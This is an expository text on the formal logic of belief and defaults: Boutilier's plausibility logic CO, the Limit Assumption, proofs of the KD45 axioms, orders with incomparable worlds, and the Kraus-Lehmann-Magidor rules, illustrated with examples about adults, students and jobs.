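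In *A Logic for Revision and Subjunctive Queries*, Boutilier adapts the argument to belief. An agent believes that he is six feet tall and considers the sentence "If I were over seven feet tall, I would play basketball." The most plausible worlds are those where he is six feet tall, so his beliefs are well defined. But there seems to be no most plausible world where he is over seven feet tall. Seven feet and half an inch is more plausible than seven feet and one inch, seven feet and a quarter of an inch is more plausible still, and so on. The limit of this series is exactly seven feet, which is not over seven feet.

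CO makes "If I were over seven feet tall, I would play basketball" true if the speaker plays basketball at every world in the series from some height downwards. A theory that evaluates the conditional only at the most plausible worlds where the speaker is over seven feet tall also makes it true, but only vacuously, because there are no most plausible worlds of that kind. For the same reason, that theory makes "If I were over seven feet tall, I would not play basketball" true.

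A defender of the Limit Assumption could choose a different ranking, one that has a most plausible height above seven feet and gives the right answer about basketball. Boutilier accepts that such a ranking exists but objects that it must violate a principle the agent may well hold, that heights closer to six feet are always more plausible. A version of CO with quantifiers can state this principle, but if heights vary continuously, no ranking that satisfies the Limit Assumption can make it true.

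The trouble also arises without continuous quantities. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, considers infinitely many independent facts. One world is closer than another if it preserves every fact that the other preserves and at least one more. If infinitely many coins all landed heads, we can ask what would have happened if infinitely many had landed tails. In any world where infinitely many did, turning one of the tails back to heads gives a closer world that still has infinitely many tails, so there is no closest world. Lewis's order leaves many worlds incomparable and so does not give a CO-model, but any connected order that keeps his strict comparisons has the same endless series of closer and closer worlds.

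An example with practical uses comes from computer science. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) compares infinite runs of a program to determine what would follow if some condition d eventually came to hold forever. It describes an infinite chain of runs with this property, each closer to the actual run than the one before. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, d can always begin to hold later.

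### Believing of every world that it is not actual

Boutilier's definition gives sensible answers in these cases, but it permits a strange state of belief. Suppose an agent is certain that the number of stars is finite and finds each number more plausible than all smaller ones. Let wₙ be the world with exactly n stars, and let qₙ be the sentence "there are exactly n stars". At wₙ₊₁ and every more plausible world there are more than n stars, so □¬qₙ is true at wₙ₊₁ and, for every n, the agent believes ¬qₙ.

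This reasoning applies to every n, so the agent believes of each world in the model that it is not the actual one. Each of these beliefs is true at almost every world, but they are not all true at any world, because ¬qₙ is false at wₙ.

This cannot happen with finitely many beliefs. Each belief has a starting point, a world such that the belief is true there and at every world at least as plausible. Among finitely many starting points, one is at least as plausible as all the rest, and all the beliefs are true there. The starting points for ¬q₀, ¬q₁, ¬q₂ and so on become more plausible without end, and no world is at least as plausible as all of them.

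Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, use a chain of the same shape to show that the standard Kripke account cannot represent some beliefs of this kind. On that account, an agent believes α exactly when α is true at every world accessible to the agent. Every world accessible to the agent who thinks about stars would have to satisfy all the beliefs ¬qₙ, and no world does. The agent would therefore have no accessible worlds and would believe contradictions as well. But a contradiction is true nowhere, so the agent does not believe any, and no accessibility relation can describe its beliefs.

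The loss does not affect the logic of belief alone. Friedman and Halpern prove that any formula whose only modal operators are belief operators is true somewhere in a finite model if it is true anywhere. Finite models always have most plausible worlds, so endless chains do not invalidate any law of belief that such formulas can express. The next section derives these laws for CO. The two accounts diverge once the language also contains quantifiers or operators for time. For each number n, the agent above believes that there are more than n stars, but it does not believe that there are more than n stars for every n, which would make the number of stars infinite. If belief were truth at a fixed set of worlds, and all the worlds contained the same numbers, the agent's beliefs about each n would imply the belief that there are infinitely many stars.

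CO* rules out part of the oddity. Every finite collection of the agent's non-modal beliefs is satisfiable, so by the compactness theorem of propositional logic the whole collection is too. CO* requires a world for every assignment of truth values, so there must be one where all these beliefs are true. In the example, every qₙ is false in this world, which is possible because CO* treats the qₙ as independent basic sentences. But if the series still has no end, the agent must rank this world below infinitely many worlds that each make one of its beliefs false.

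### The case for keeping the assumption

John Pollock and Hans Herzberger regarded such failures as a decisive reason to keep the Limit Assumption. Lewis states two principles that hold for counterfactuals under the assumption and can fail without it. Applied to belief, the Consistency Principle is that an agent's beliefs can all be true together, and the Consequence Principle is that an agent believes whatever its beliefs jointly imply, even if there are infinitely many of them. The agent with the stars violates both principles. Its beliefs are not all true at any world in the model, so within the model they jointly imply everything, but the agent does not believe everything.

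How much this matters depends on what we want from a logic of belief. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so the agent can never derive a contradiction from its beliefs about the stars. But it is hard to say what such an agent thinks the world is like, which is what modeling belief as a set of live possibilities was meant to explain.

Robert Stalnaker defends the assumption by denying that every tiny difference counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in most conversations about the printed line there is a smallest difference that anyone cares about, perhaps a millimetre, and worlds that differ by less are equally close, so the series has an end. If every difference does matter, Stalnaker thinks it is inappropriate to suppose "if this line were more than an inch long", just as it is inappropriate to speak of the shortest line longer than an inch.

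This is a good answer for lines and heights, and it has some force for the stars. An agent who stopped distinguishing numbers above some enormous bound would have a set of most plausible worlds, with no opinion about which of them was actual, and would no longer rule out every number one by one. The answer is less convincing for the coins, because the agent would have to ignore all but finitely many of them. Lewis agrees that such coarse-graining is always formally available, but thinks it is an open question whether an intuitively adequate analysis can include it. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) calls the assumption very strong and finds no justification for it except that it avoids degenerate cases.

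Defining belief as [some]□α does not force a choice between these positions. Anyone who thinks a reasonable ranking must have most plausible worlds can add that as a separate condition, and belief will then be truth at those worlds. If belief were instead defined as truth at the most plausible worlds, dropping the condition would make agents whose rankings have no such worlds believe everything.

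## Why belief obeys weak S5

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls KD45, or weak S5, "perhaps the most dominant formalization of doxastic logic", which is the logic of belief. With B in place of the box, its axioms are:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B(α → β) → (Bα → Bβ) | An agent who believes an implication and its antecedent believes its consequent |
| D | Bα → ¬B¬α | An agent never believes both a sentence and its negation |
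| 4 | Bα → BBα | An agent who believes something believes that it believes it |
| 5 | ¬Bα → B¬Bα | An agent who does not believe something believes that it does not believe it |

Weak S5 also requires the agent to believe every theorem. This holds in CO because a theorem α is true at every world, so □α is too. Boutilier says the axioms are easy to verify for Bα = [some]□α but does not write out the proofs. Among the proofs of K, D, 4 and 5, only those of K and D depend on how the worlds are ordered.

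### Proofs of the four axioms

A witness for the belief that α is a world where □α is true. An agent believes α when there is at least one witness.

For K, suppose the agent believes α → β and α. The two beliefs may have different witnesses, say w for α → β and v for α. By connectedness, one of these worlds sees the other. The world that is seen is the more plausible one, and it is a witness for both beliefs. If w sees v, then by transitivity w sees everything that v sees, so α → β is true at all the worlds v sees. Since α is also true at all those worlds, so is β, and v is a witness for β. If v sees w instead, w is a witness for β by the same argument.

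For D, suppose w is a witness for α and v is a witness for ¬α. If w sees v, then α is true at v. But v sees itself, so ¬α is also true at v, which is impossible. If v sees w, the same contradiction arises at w. This proof needs connectedness but not transitivity.

Axioms 4 and 5 hold because the [some] at the front of Bα gives Bα the same truth value at every world. If Bα is true at every world, then so is □Bα, and the agent believes Bα. If Bα is false at every world, then □¬Bα is true at every world, and the agent believes ¬Bα. This argument works for any relation R. Belief satisfies both axioms because all the worlds share one ranking, while the box of a plausibility ranking satisfies 4, because R is transitive, but fails 5.

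The introspection axioms and D together make the agent infallible about what it believes. Suppose it believes that it believes α. If it did not believe α, then by axiom 5 it would believe that it did not, which contradicts D. Likewise, if the agent believes that it does not believe α, axiom 4 and D imply that it does not.

Nested beliefs therefore add no information. For example, B(Bα ∨ β) is equivalent to Bα ∨ Bβ. If Bα is true, both sides are true. If Bα is false, it is false at every world, so Bα ∨ β is true at exactly the worlds where β is.

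There are true sentences that the agent cannot believe. For example, in the five-world model, the sentence a ∧ ¬Ba, "this person is an adult but the agent does not believe it", is true at the world of the employed adult. To believe it, the agent would have to believe a and also believe that it does not believe a. We have just seen that the second belief would have to be correct, so the agent would both believe a and not believe a, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore, who noticed how odd it is to assert "it is raining but I don't believe it".

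### False beliefs

Axiom T, Bα → α, fails whenever one of the agent's beliefs is false at the actual world. For example, in the five-world model the agent believes ¬s, which is false at (a, s, ¬e). T holds at level 0, since everything the agent believes is true there. It also holds throughout any model in which all worlds are equally plausible, because the agent then believes only what is true at every world.

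Although T is not valid, the agent always believes it. If Bα is true, then any witness for α is also a witness for Bα → α. If Bα is false, Bα → α is true everywhere. So the agent believes, of each sentence, that it does not falsely believe that sentence, even when it does. By K, it also believes that any finite number of its beliefs are all true, which conflicts with the ordinary expectation that some of one's beliefs are mistaken. The lottery paradox raises a similar doubt about believing conjunctions.

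### No other laws of belief

Every law of belief that holds in all CO-models follows from KD45 if it contains no modal operator other than B. To prove this, we take such a sentence φ that KD45 does not prove and build a CO-model where φ is false.

Friedman and Halpern cite the standard completeness theorem for KD45. By that theorem, φ is false at some world w of a Kripke model whose accessibility relation satisfies the conditions for D, 4 and 5. Let C be the set of worlds accessible from w, meaning those compatible with what the agent believes at w.

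- By the condition for D, C contains at least one world.
- By the condition for 5, every world in C sees every world in C.
- By the condition for 4, no world in C sees a world outside C.

So the worlds accessible from w, and from each world in C, are exactly the worlds in C. At w and at each world in C, the agent believes α exactly when α is true throughout C. We can discard all other worlds without affecting the truth of φ at w.

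We put the worlds in C on level 0 of a stack, and w on level 1 if it is not in C. In this stack, [some]□α is true exactly when α is true throughout C, so every sentence built with B keeps its truth value. So φ is still false at w, and the stack is a CO-model.

Suppose, for instance, that it is raining at w and the agent believes it is dry. In the Kripke model, the only world accessible from w is a dry one, which is also accessible from itself. In the stack, the dry world is at level 0 and the rainy one is at level 1. The relation has changed, because w is now accessible from itself too, but the agent still believes it is dry.

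The same laws hold in CO*, because we can add every missing combination of truth values at a level less plausible than all the existing ones without changing the agent's beliefs.

The construction never needs more than two levels, which shows that the language of belief can describe little of a ranking. For example, if we merge levels 1 and 2 of the five-world model, none of the agent's beliefs about the person changes. But the employed and unemployed graduate students become equally plausible, so the default "graduate students are normally not employed" becomes false.

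Some authors use the name "weak S5" for K45, the system without D. In *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025), the accessibility relation for belief satisfies the conditions for D, 4 and 5. Dropping the condition for D gives K45 and allows worlds from which no world is accessible, where the agent believes every sentence. Boutilier evidently means KD45, since he notes that Bα and B¬α are inconsistent with each other.

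### When worlds cannot be compared

Some natural ways of ranking worlds violate connectedness. Friedman and Halpern discuss a circuit that adds three binary digits using five components: two XOR gates, X₁ and X₂, two AND gates, A₁ and A₂, and an OR gate, O₁. On one test both outputs are wrong. A fault in X₁ alone would explain this, as would faults in both X₂ and O₁ or in both X₂ and A₂.

If the components are equally likely to fail, ranking worlds by their number of faults makes sense. This order is connected, and the agent believes that X₁ is faulty. But if the components may fail at very different rates, two unlikely faults could be more plausible than one very unlikely fault. In Friedman and Halpern's second ranking, one world is therefore more plausible than another only if the first's faulty components are a proper subset of the second's. A world where only X₁ is faulty is then incomparable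 with a world where only X₂ and O₁ are.

This example uses only the worlds that fit the test results. A world where only X₁ is faulty can access only worlds with that same single fault, so "X₁ is faulty" is true at all of them. A world where only X₂ and O₁ are faulty can access only worlds with those same two faults, so "X₁ is not faulty" is true at all of them. If belief is defined as [some]□α, the agent believes both sentences, so D fails. K also fails, because it would let us infer from these two beliefs that the agent believes a contradiction, which has no witness. Axioms 4 and 5 still hold because they do not depend on the order.

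The agent that Friedman and Halpern describe more sensibly believes that one of the three smallest sets of faults is the right one, without believing that any particular one is. To get this result, we can replace [some]□α with [all]◇□α, Kratzer's condition for necessity, which requires every world to see a witness. A world where only X₂ and O₁ are faulty sees no witness for "X₁ is faulty", so the agent does not believe that X₁ is faulty. But every world sees a world with one of the smallest sets of faults, and that world is a witness for the disjunction of the three diagnoses.

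The new definition restores all four axioms in any order that is reflexive and transitive:

- K: Suppose the agent believes α → β and α. Any world w sees a witness v for α → β, and v sees a witness u for α. By transitivity, u is also a witness for α → β, and hence for β, and w sees u.
- D: Suppose the agent believes both α and ¬α. Any world sees a witness v for α, and v sees a witness u for ¬α. Then α is true at u because v sees u, and ¬α is true at u because u sees itself.
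- 4 and 5: A sentence beginning with [all] has the same truth value at every world, so the earlier argument applies.

No further laws hold here either, because CO-models are among these orders and the two definitions agree on them.

CT4O is Boutilier's logic for orders that need not be connected, which he mentions in his paper on possibility as a natural generalization of CO. In CT4O, [some]□α cannot serve as the belief operator without allowing contradictory beliefs. In *Abduction as belief revision*, Boutilier and Becher (1995) instead define belief in α as the conditional ⊤ ⇒ α, where ⊤ is a tautology. The conditional A ⇒ B stands for [all](A → ◇(A ∧ □(A → B))) in CT4O, so with ⊤ for A and α for B it reduces to [all]◇□α. When they model belief revision, they also require all the most plausible worlds to form one cluster. This initially rules out conflicting top worlds like those in the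 circuit example, but conflicts can still arise among the most plausible worlds where some new piece of information is true.

Boutilier and Becher also keep the weaker formula as a separate conditional. It holds if some most plausible cluster of A-worlds supports the consequent, even if another supports the opposite. They use it to reconstruct David Poole's Theorist, a system that can offer conflicting explanations of the same observation. The conditional suits this purpose because both C and ¬C may follow from A while C ∧ ¬C does not. When worlds are incomparable, [some]□α is therefore better read as "there is a coherent case for α" than as "the agent believes α".

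Logicians have also reached [all]◇□α by defining belief in terms of evidence. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) treats a piece of evidence as a set of worlds. An agent believes α if it has evidence that implies α and is compatible with every other piece of evidence it has. In a plausibility order, we can count a non-empty set of worlds as evidence if it contains every world that its members see. Each world, together with the worlds it sees, is then a piece of evidence. The definition therefore requires every world to see some world where □α is true, which is [all]◇□α. According to *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017), an earlier evidence-based definition by Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit allowed inconsistent beliefs, and the topological definition was designed to rule them out.

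The [all] at the front also matters, because axiom 5 can fail if □ replaces it. In *The Topology of Full and Weak Belief*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2014) study a belief operator that on a plausibility order amounts to □◇□α, and they obtain a weakened version of KD45. A model with three worlds shows how axiom 5 fails for this operator. Let w see itself and two incomparable worlds, u and v, which each see only themselves, and let p be true at u and false at v. At w the agent does not believe p, because v sees only itself and p is false there. But at u the agent does believe p, so at w the agent does not believe ¬Bp, and axiom 5 fails.

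| Definition of belief | Order | K | D | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [some]□α | connected | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [some]□α | incomparable worlds allowed | no | no | yes | yes |
| [all]◇□α | incomparable worlds allowed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| □◇□α | incomparable worlds allowed | yes | yes | yes | no |

The three definitions are equivalent in a connected order. Connectedness is thus a convenience where belief is concerned, but without it the default conditional no longer satisfies Rational Monotony.

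### When each world has its own ranking

Friedman and Halpern think partial orders are less necessary than they appear. The usual argument for them is that an agent may be unable to say which of two things is more plausible, but such an agent might instead be unsure which of several connected rankings is correct. To represent this, they assign a ranking to each world, so that the agent can be uncertain about the ranking too.

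Introspection is then no longer guaranteed. Suppose the ranking at w has a single most plausible world v, where p is true, and the ranking at v has a single most plausible world u, where p is false. If we read the agent's beliefs at each world directly from the ranking there, the agent at w believes p but believes that it believes ¬p.

When there are most plausible worlds, belief obeys KD45 if every world that is most plausible at w has the same most plausible worlds as w. Friedman and Halpern's condition of uniformity, which Lewis called absoluteness, is stronger. It requires every world to which the agent assigns any plausibility at w to have the same plausibility ranking as w. Uniformity gives introspection about conditionals as well as beliefs, because a default has the same truth value at all these worlds as it has at w.

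Their example shows why one might still want more than one ranking. Two tribes live on an island, the Rightfeet, who usually tell the truth, and the Leftfeet, who usually lie. Alice, a visitor, meets Bob and does not know his tribe. What Bob says is plausible in the worlds where he is a Rightfoot, and its negation is plausible in the worlds where he is a Leftfoot. We can satisfy uniformity by giving each group of worlds its own ranking that covers only that group. But if Alice's beliefs came directly from the ranking at the actual world, she would believe that Bob was a Rightfoot whenever he was one, although she has no information about his tribe.

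Friedman and Halpern avoid this by defining Alice as believing α if she knows that α is more plausible than ¬α. This means that α is more plausible in the ranking of every world she cannot distinguish from the actual one. In the example, she has no belief about Bob's tribe, and hearing Bob say something does not by itself lead her to believe it or its negation.

On this definition, introspection does not require uniformity. Alice has the same beliefs at all the worlds she cannot tell apart, because she consults the same set of rankings at each of them. If each of those rankings contains only worlds she cannot rule out, then she has the same beliefs at every world in them, so she believes that she has those beliefs. Friedman and Halpern call this condition on the rankings consistency and prove that it yields K45. If each ranking also gives some plausibility to at least one world, the result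 is KD45. Throughout, they assume rankings under which an agent who believes two statements also believes their conjunction, as K requires.

In CO, by contrast, the agent has full insight into its own ranking. Comparisons of plausibility and entrenchment begin with [all], so the argument for axioms 4 and 5 applies to them too. For example, the agent in the five-world model believes that s → ¬e is more entrenched than ¬s. CO cannot represent the person in Friedman and Halpern's example, who has not yet learned that summers in San Francisco are normally dry. Their system can represent this person, and its belief operator still satisfies KD45. One can therefore accept introspection about beliefs without accepting introspection about degrees of plausibility.

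### Do believers draw every conclusion?

In *Doxastic Logic*, Caie distinguishes three things a logic of belief might describe: the beliefs of actual agents, the beliefs of idealized agents, and the beliefs an agent must have to be rational. The axioms are much easier to defend on the second and third readings.

K and the rule about theorems together imply that the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including all tautologies. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and it is absurd as a description of people. A truth table to check whether a sentence built from 300 basic sentences is a tautology would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist, but none is known to be fast in every case.

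Giving up K would not solve the problem. In an order with incomparable worlds, belief as [some]□α violates K, but the agent still believes every tautology. The agent also believes every consequence of each single belief, because if α implies β, a witness for α is also a witness for β. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) points out that omniscience takes several forms, including closure under logical equivalence. Equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds, so no ranking of possible worlds can represent an agent who believes one but not the other.

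One reply is to accept the idealization, as *Prioritized Autoepistemic Logic* does when it describes its agents as ideally rational, omniscient and capable of introspection. This is reasonable if we want to know which conclusions a set of beliefs supports, but it is less attractive as a norm for people. Nobody is irrational for failing to notice a consequence whose shortest proof fills a thousand pages, and nobody ought to spend time believing endless disjunctions of what she already believes with irrelevant sentences. A more modest norm would require only that someone who believes α not reject what she can see follows from it.

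Another reply is that B represents implicit belief, which is what would have to be true if the agent's explicit beliefs were true. Someone who queries a database usually wants to know what follows from its contents, even if nobody has stored the answer, and Boutilier has a similar use in mind. But implicit beliefs do not explain what people do. A traveler who has read that the museum is closed on Mondays and knows that today is Monday may still walk there because she has not put the two facts together.

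Logics of awareness keep the implicit operator and add a second condition, so that an agent explicitly believes α if it implicitly believes α and is aware of α. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) takes this approach to knowledge. An agent in this system may explicitly know φ without explicitly knowing something that φ implies, but only if it is unaware of the implied sentence. It is still logically omniscient about the sentences it is aware of. This kind of awareness explains why someone who has never heard of quarks has no explicit beliefs about them, but it does not explain the traveler, because she has considered both facts and has every concept she needs.

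Hyperintensional logics distinguish between sentences that are true at exactly the same worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* applies this approach to ignorance, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) applies it to intention, dropping the principle that someone who intends one thing intends everything logically equivalent to it. The approach can represent the believers that possible worlds cannot, but we have to decide how much logical ability to give the agent. If the agent can fail to draw any inference, however simple, its beliefs satisfy no interesting laws. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes the task as balancing idealization against the agent's logical capabilities. The plausibility ranking does not determine where that balance lies.

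### Do believers know their own minds?

Axiom 5 is the more controversial introspection axiom, partly because of an argument that it fails for knowledge. Someone who falsely believes that the bank is open does not know that it is open, but she thinks she knows, so she does not know that she doesn't know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives a formal model of knowledge in which axiom 4 is valid and axiom 5 is not. The bank example does not carry over to belief, because whether she believes that the bank is open does not depend on whether it is. Robert Stalnaker derives KD45 for belief from a logic of knowledge that lacks axiom 5.

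Other objections do apply to belief. Someone who has never heard of the city of Bobo-Dioulasso does not believe that it has an airport. Axiom 5 then requires her to believe that she does not believe this, which seems to need a concept she lacks. A defender can answer that the belief is implicit, and that she would recognize her lack of an opinion as soon as she was asked. Another reply is to restrict the axiom to sentences the agent is aware of. In the 2025 awareness logic, axiom 5 becomes valid for explicit knowledge when the agent is aware of the sentence, but axiom 4 remains invalid. The common view that axiom 4 is safer than axiom 5 therefore depends on which attitude we are modeling.

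Self-deception is harder to explain away, because it does not come from a missing concept. A manager may sincerely say that she thinks men and women are equally competent, while all her promotion decisions suggest that she does not think so. If her decisions are the better evidence of what she believes, then she is wrong about her own belief. KD45 excludes this, since axiom 5 and D together imply that anyone who believes that she believes something does believe it. Reflection may not help her, because it is what produces the mistaken report. If her sincere report settled what she believes, her beliefs would no longer explain her decisions. The introspection axioms are best seen as part of the idealization. In CO they follow from evaluating every belief, including beliefs about beliefs, with the same ranking.

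Perfect introspection also limits what an agent can talk about. Suppose a sentence λ, such as "the agent does not believe this sentence", is true at exactly the worlds where the agent does not believe λ. Bλ has the same truth value at every world. If Bλ is true, λ is false everywhere, and the agent cannot believe it. If Bλ is false, λ is true everywhere, and the agent must believe it. So no CO-model can contain such a sentence. The contradiction does not depend on axiom 5, since K, D, 4 and the rule about theorems are enough to derive it once λ ↔ ¬Bλ is a theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that a related problem arises in a logic of knowledge and belief by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, whose belief operator also satisfies D and 4. The language of CO avoids this problem because its sentences cannot refer to themselves, but a language that allowed self-reference would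 force us to give up one of these principles.

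## The conditional "if A, normally B" and its rules

A CO-model may have no most plausible worlds where the antecedent of a default is true, so Boutilier defines the default conditional with the same device as belief. In the 1991 definition, α ⇒ β stands for

[all]¬α ∨ [some](α ∧ □(α → β)).

The first half makes the conditional trivially true when α is true nowhere in the model. The second half requires an α-world w such that β is true at every α-world that w sees. As with belief, we call w a witness for the conditional. The same argument shows that if there are most plausible, or best, α-worlds, a witness exists exactly when β is true at all of them.

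In the five-world model, the witness for s ⇒ ¬e is the unemployed graduate student world (a, s, ¬e), because the only s-world it sees is itself. There is no witness for s ⇒ e, because the employed student world on level 2 sees the unemployed student world on level 1.

Belief is the special case in which the antecedent is a tautology ⊤. Then [all]¬⊤ is false and ⊤ → β is equivalent to β, so ⊤ ⇒ β reduces to [some]□β, which is the definition of Bβ. More generally, α ⇒ β means that the agent believes β on the supposition that α, so logicians also call it conditional belief.

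A default also amounts to a comparison of plausibility. Boutilier proves that α ⇒ β is true exactly when α ∧ β is strictly more plausible than α ∧ ¬β, or α is impossible. By definition, α ∧ ¬β is at least as plausible as α ∧ β if every world where α ∧ β is true sees a world where α ∧ ¬β is true. This fails exactly when some world satisfies α ∧ β and □(α → β). At any world that sees itself, α and □(α → β) already imply β, so we can drop β, which leaves the second half of the definition of α ⇒ β. The default s ⇒ ¬e therefore only ranks students without jobs above students with jobs, and doesn't determine how plausible graduate students are.

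### Why the more specific default wins

The three premises from the beginning are a ⇒ e, s ⇒ a and s ⇒ ¬e. To keep the argument short, we assume that best worlds exist and that graduate students are possible. At the best s-worlds, a and ¬e are both true. Every (s ∧ a)-world is an s-world, so the best s-worlds are also the best (s ∧ a)-worlds. Therefore (s ∧ a) ⇒ ¬e.

The opposite conclusion, (s ∧ a) ⇒ e, does not follow, because it is false in the five-world model, which satisfies all three premises. Adding this conditional as a fourth premise would rule out graduate students altogether, since the best worlds for s ∧ a would have to satisfy both e and ¬e.

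The default about students overrides the default about adults without an explicit priority rule, because the premises imply that students are less plausible than adults. Suppose the best s-worlds were as plausible as the best a-worlds. Since a is true at them, they would be among the best a-worlds, and by a ⇒ e the students in them would have jobs, which contradicts s ⇒ ¬e. So the best a-worlds are strictly more plausible than the best s-worlds and contain no graduate students, which gives a ⇒ ¬s, "adults are normally not graduate students".

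Read as defaults, the premises imply only that graduate students are unusual adults, whereas as material conditionals they implied that nobody was a graduate student. Kraus and colleagues draw further conclusions of this kind from parallel premises about birds and penguins. One of these conclusions, translated to our example, is e ⇒ ¬s, "people with jobs are normally not graduate students".

When two defaults conflict and neither is more specific, the logic gives neither priority. Kraus and colleagues suppose that teenagers are normally poor and normally students, that poor people normally have jobs, and that students normally do not. These defaults don't determine whether teenagers normally have jobs, but they do imply that people are normally not both poor and students, and that people are normally not teenagers.

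### Patterns that fail

Three familiar patterns of inference are valid for the material conditional but fail for ⇒. The five-world model contains a counterexample to each.

| Pattern | True in the model | False in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the antecedent: from α ⇒ γ to (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ | a ⇒ e | (a ∧ s) ⇒ e |
| Transitivity: from α ⇒ β and β ⇒ γ to α ⇒ γ | s ⇒ a and a ⇒ e | s ⇒ e |
| Contraposition: from α ⇒ β to ¬β ⇒ ¬α | a ⇒ ¬s | s ⇒ ¬a |

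Contraposition is invalid, but it can look valid because its conclusion is often true for other reasons. In the five-world model, a ⇒ e is true, and so is ¬e ⇒ ¬a, because the only level 0 person without a job is a child. If we move the child to level 1, the best worlds without a job include two adults, so ¬e ⇒ ¬a becomes false while a ⇒ e stays true.

Kraus and colleagues show that nonmonotonic inference requires giving up all of these patterns. The conditional (α ∧ β) ⇒ α is always true, so with transitivity α ⇒ γ would give (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ, which is strengthening the antecedent. Contraposition has the same result. From α ⇒ γ it gives ¬γ ⇒ ¬α. Since ¬α implies ¬(α ∧ β), we may weaken the consequent to get ¬γ ⇒ ¬(α ∧ β), and a second contraposition gives (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ.

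### The rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor

System P consists of six rules. Each has a simple justification in terms of best worlds.

| Rule | From | Infer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | (no premise) | α ⇒ α | α is true at the best α-worlds |
| Left Logical Equivalence | α ⇒ γ, if α and β are logically equivalent | β ⇒ γ | equivalent sentences have the same best worlds |
| Right Weakening | γ ⇒ α, if α logically implies β | γ ⇒ β | β is true wherever α is |
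| And | α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ | α ⇒ (β ∧ γ) | both consequents are true at the same best α-worlds |
| Or | α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ | (α ∨ β) ⇒ γ | every best world for α ∨ β is a best α-world or a best β-world |
| Cautious Monotony | α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ | (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ | if β is true at all the best α-worlds, they are also the best worlds for α ∧ β |

Cautious Monotony is what remains of strengthening the antecedent: we may add a fact to the antecedent if we already expected it.

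In CO the rules hold even when there are no best worlds. For Cautious Monotony, suppose α is possible, and let w be a witness for α ⇒ β and v a witness for α ⇒ γ. By connectedness, one of these two worlds, call it u, is accessible from the other. α is true at u, and every α-world accessible from u satisfies both β and γ. So u satisfies α ∧ β and is a witness for (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ.

A definition that refers directly to the most normal worlds can violate Cautious Monotony when no such worlds exist. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, describe an endless series of ever more normal worlds in which p is true only at the least normal one. Because the series has no most normal world, "normally, a contradiction" is vacuously true in Delgrande's logic N. Cautious Monotony would then let us infer "if p, normally a contradiction", but this is false because there is a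 most normal world where p is true. Lehmann and Magidor avoid this problem by requiring their models to be smooth, which is a form of the Limit Assumption for orders that may leave worlds incomparable. Boutilier's definition avoids it without requiring smoothness, because no world satisfies □⊥ if every world sees itself.

Two further rules follow from the six:

- Cut: from α ⇒ β and (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ γ.
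- S: from (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ, infer α ⇒ (β → γ).

Cut replaces transitivity. To infer that students normally have jobs from the fact that they are normally adults, we need "adults who are students normally have jobs", not just "adults normally have jobs". Kraus and colleagues defend Cut and Cautious Monotony with a racehorse called Fireball. By Cut, if we expect rain tonight and think that Fireball will normally win tomorrow if it rains, we should expect Fireball to win. By Cautious Monotony, if we expect both rain and a win for Fireball, we should still expect the win once it rains. Together, the two rules mean that learning something we already expected changes none of our expectations.

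The derivation of S uses Or. Given (α ∧ β) ⇒ γ, Right Weakening yields (α ∧ β) ⇒ (β → γ). We also have (α ∧ ¬β) ⇒ (β → γ), because the antecedent entails ¬β. Or combines the two cases into α ⇒ (β → γ).

With these rules we can prove a ⇒ ¬s without mentioning worlds:

1. (a ∧ s) ⇒ ¬e, from s ⇒ a and s ⇒ ¬e by Cautious Monotony
2. a ⇒ (s → ¬e), from step 1 by S
3. a ⇒ (e ∧ (s → ¬e)), from a ⇒ e and step 2 by And
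4. a ⇒ ¬s, from step 3 by Right Weakening

The first step needs only the weaker system C, which lacks the Or rule. Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues give a similar example in *A Tableaux Calculus for KLM Preferential and Cumulative Logics*. System C is enough to infer that adult students normally do not work, but inferring that adults are normally not retired requires system P.

### Doubts about the rules

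Most objections to the rules come from reading "normally" in some other way. One such reading is that α ⇒ β means the probability of β given α is at least some threshold, say 0.9. Cut then fails. If 90% of α-cases are β-cases, and 90% of the cases where α and β are both true are γ-cases, γ may be true in only 81% of α-cases. Cautious Monotony also fails. Out of 100 α-cases, let β be true in 90, γ in 90 and both in 80. Then γ is true in 80 of the 90 β-cases, just under 89%. Kraus and colleagues accept that someone may think confidence should decrease along a chain of inferences, and that such a person should reject Cut. Under their own conditional, a normal conclusion is as secure as the assumptions behind it.

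The And rule conflicts with "most" in the same way. If 60% of adults are married and 60% own a car, perhaps only 20% are married and own a car. Delgrande, in *What's in a Default?*, lists "most birds fly" as one of five things that "birds fly" could mean, and argues that the usual default logics cannot be about proportions. He also reports a harder problem for "normally" itself. Every human is presumably exceptional in some way, so no one is normal in every way. But the And rule lets us combine all the normal features of people into one consequent, and the best worlds must then contain a person who has all of them.

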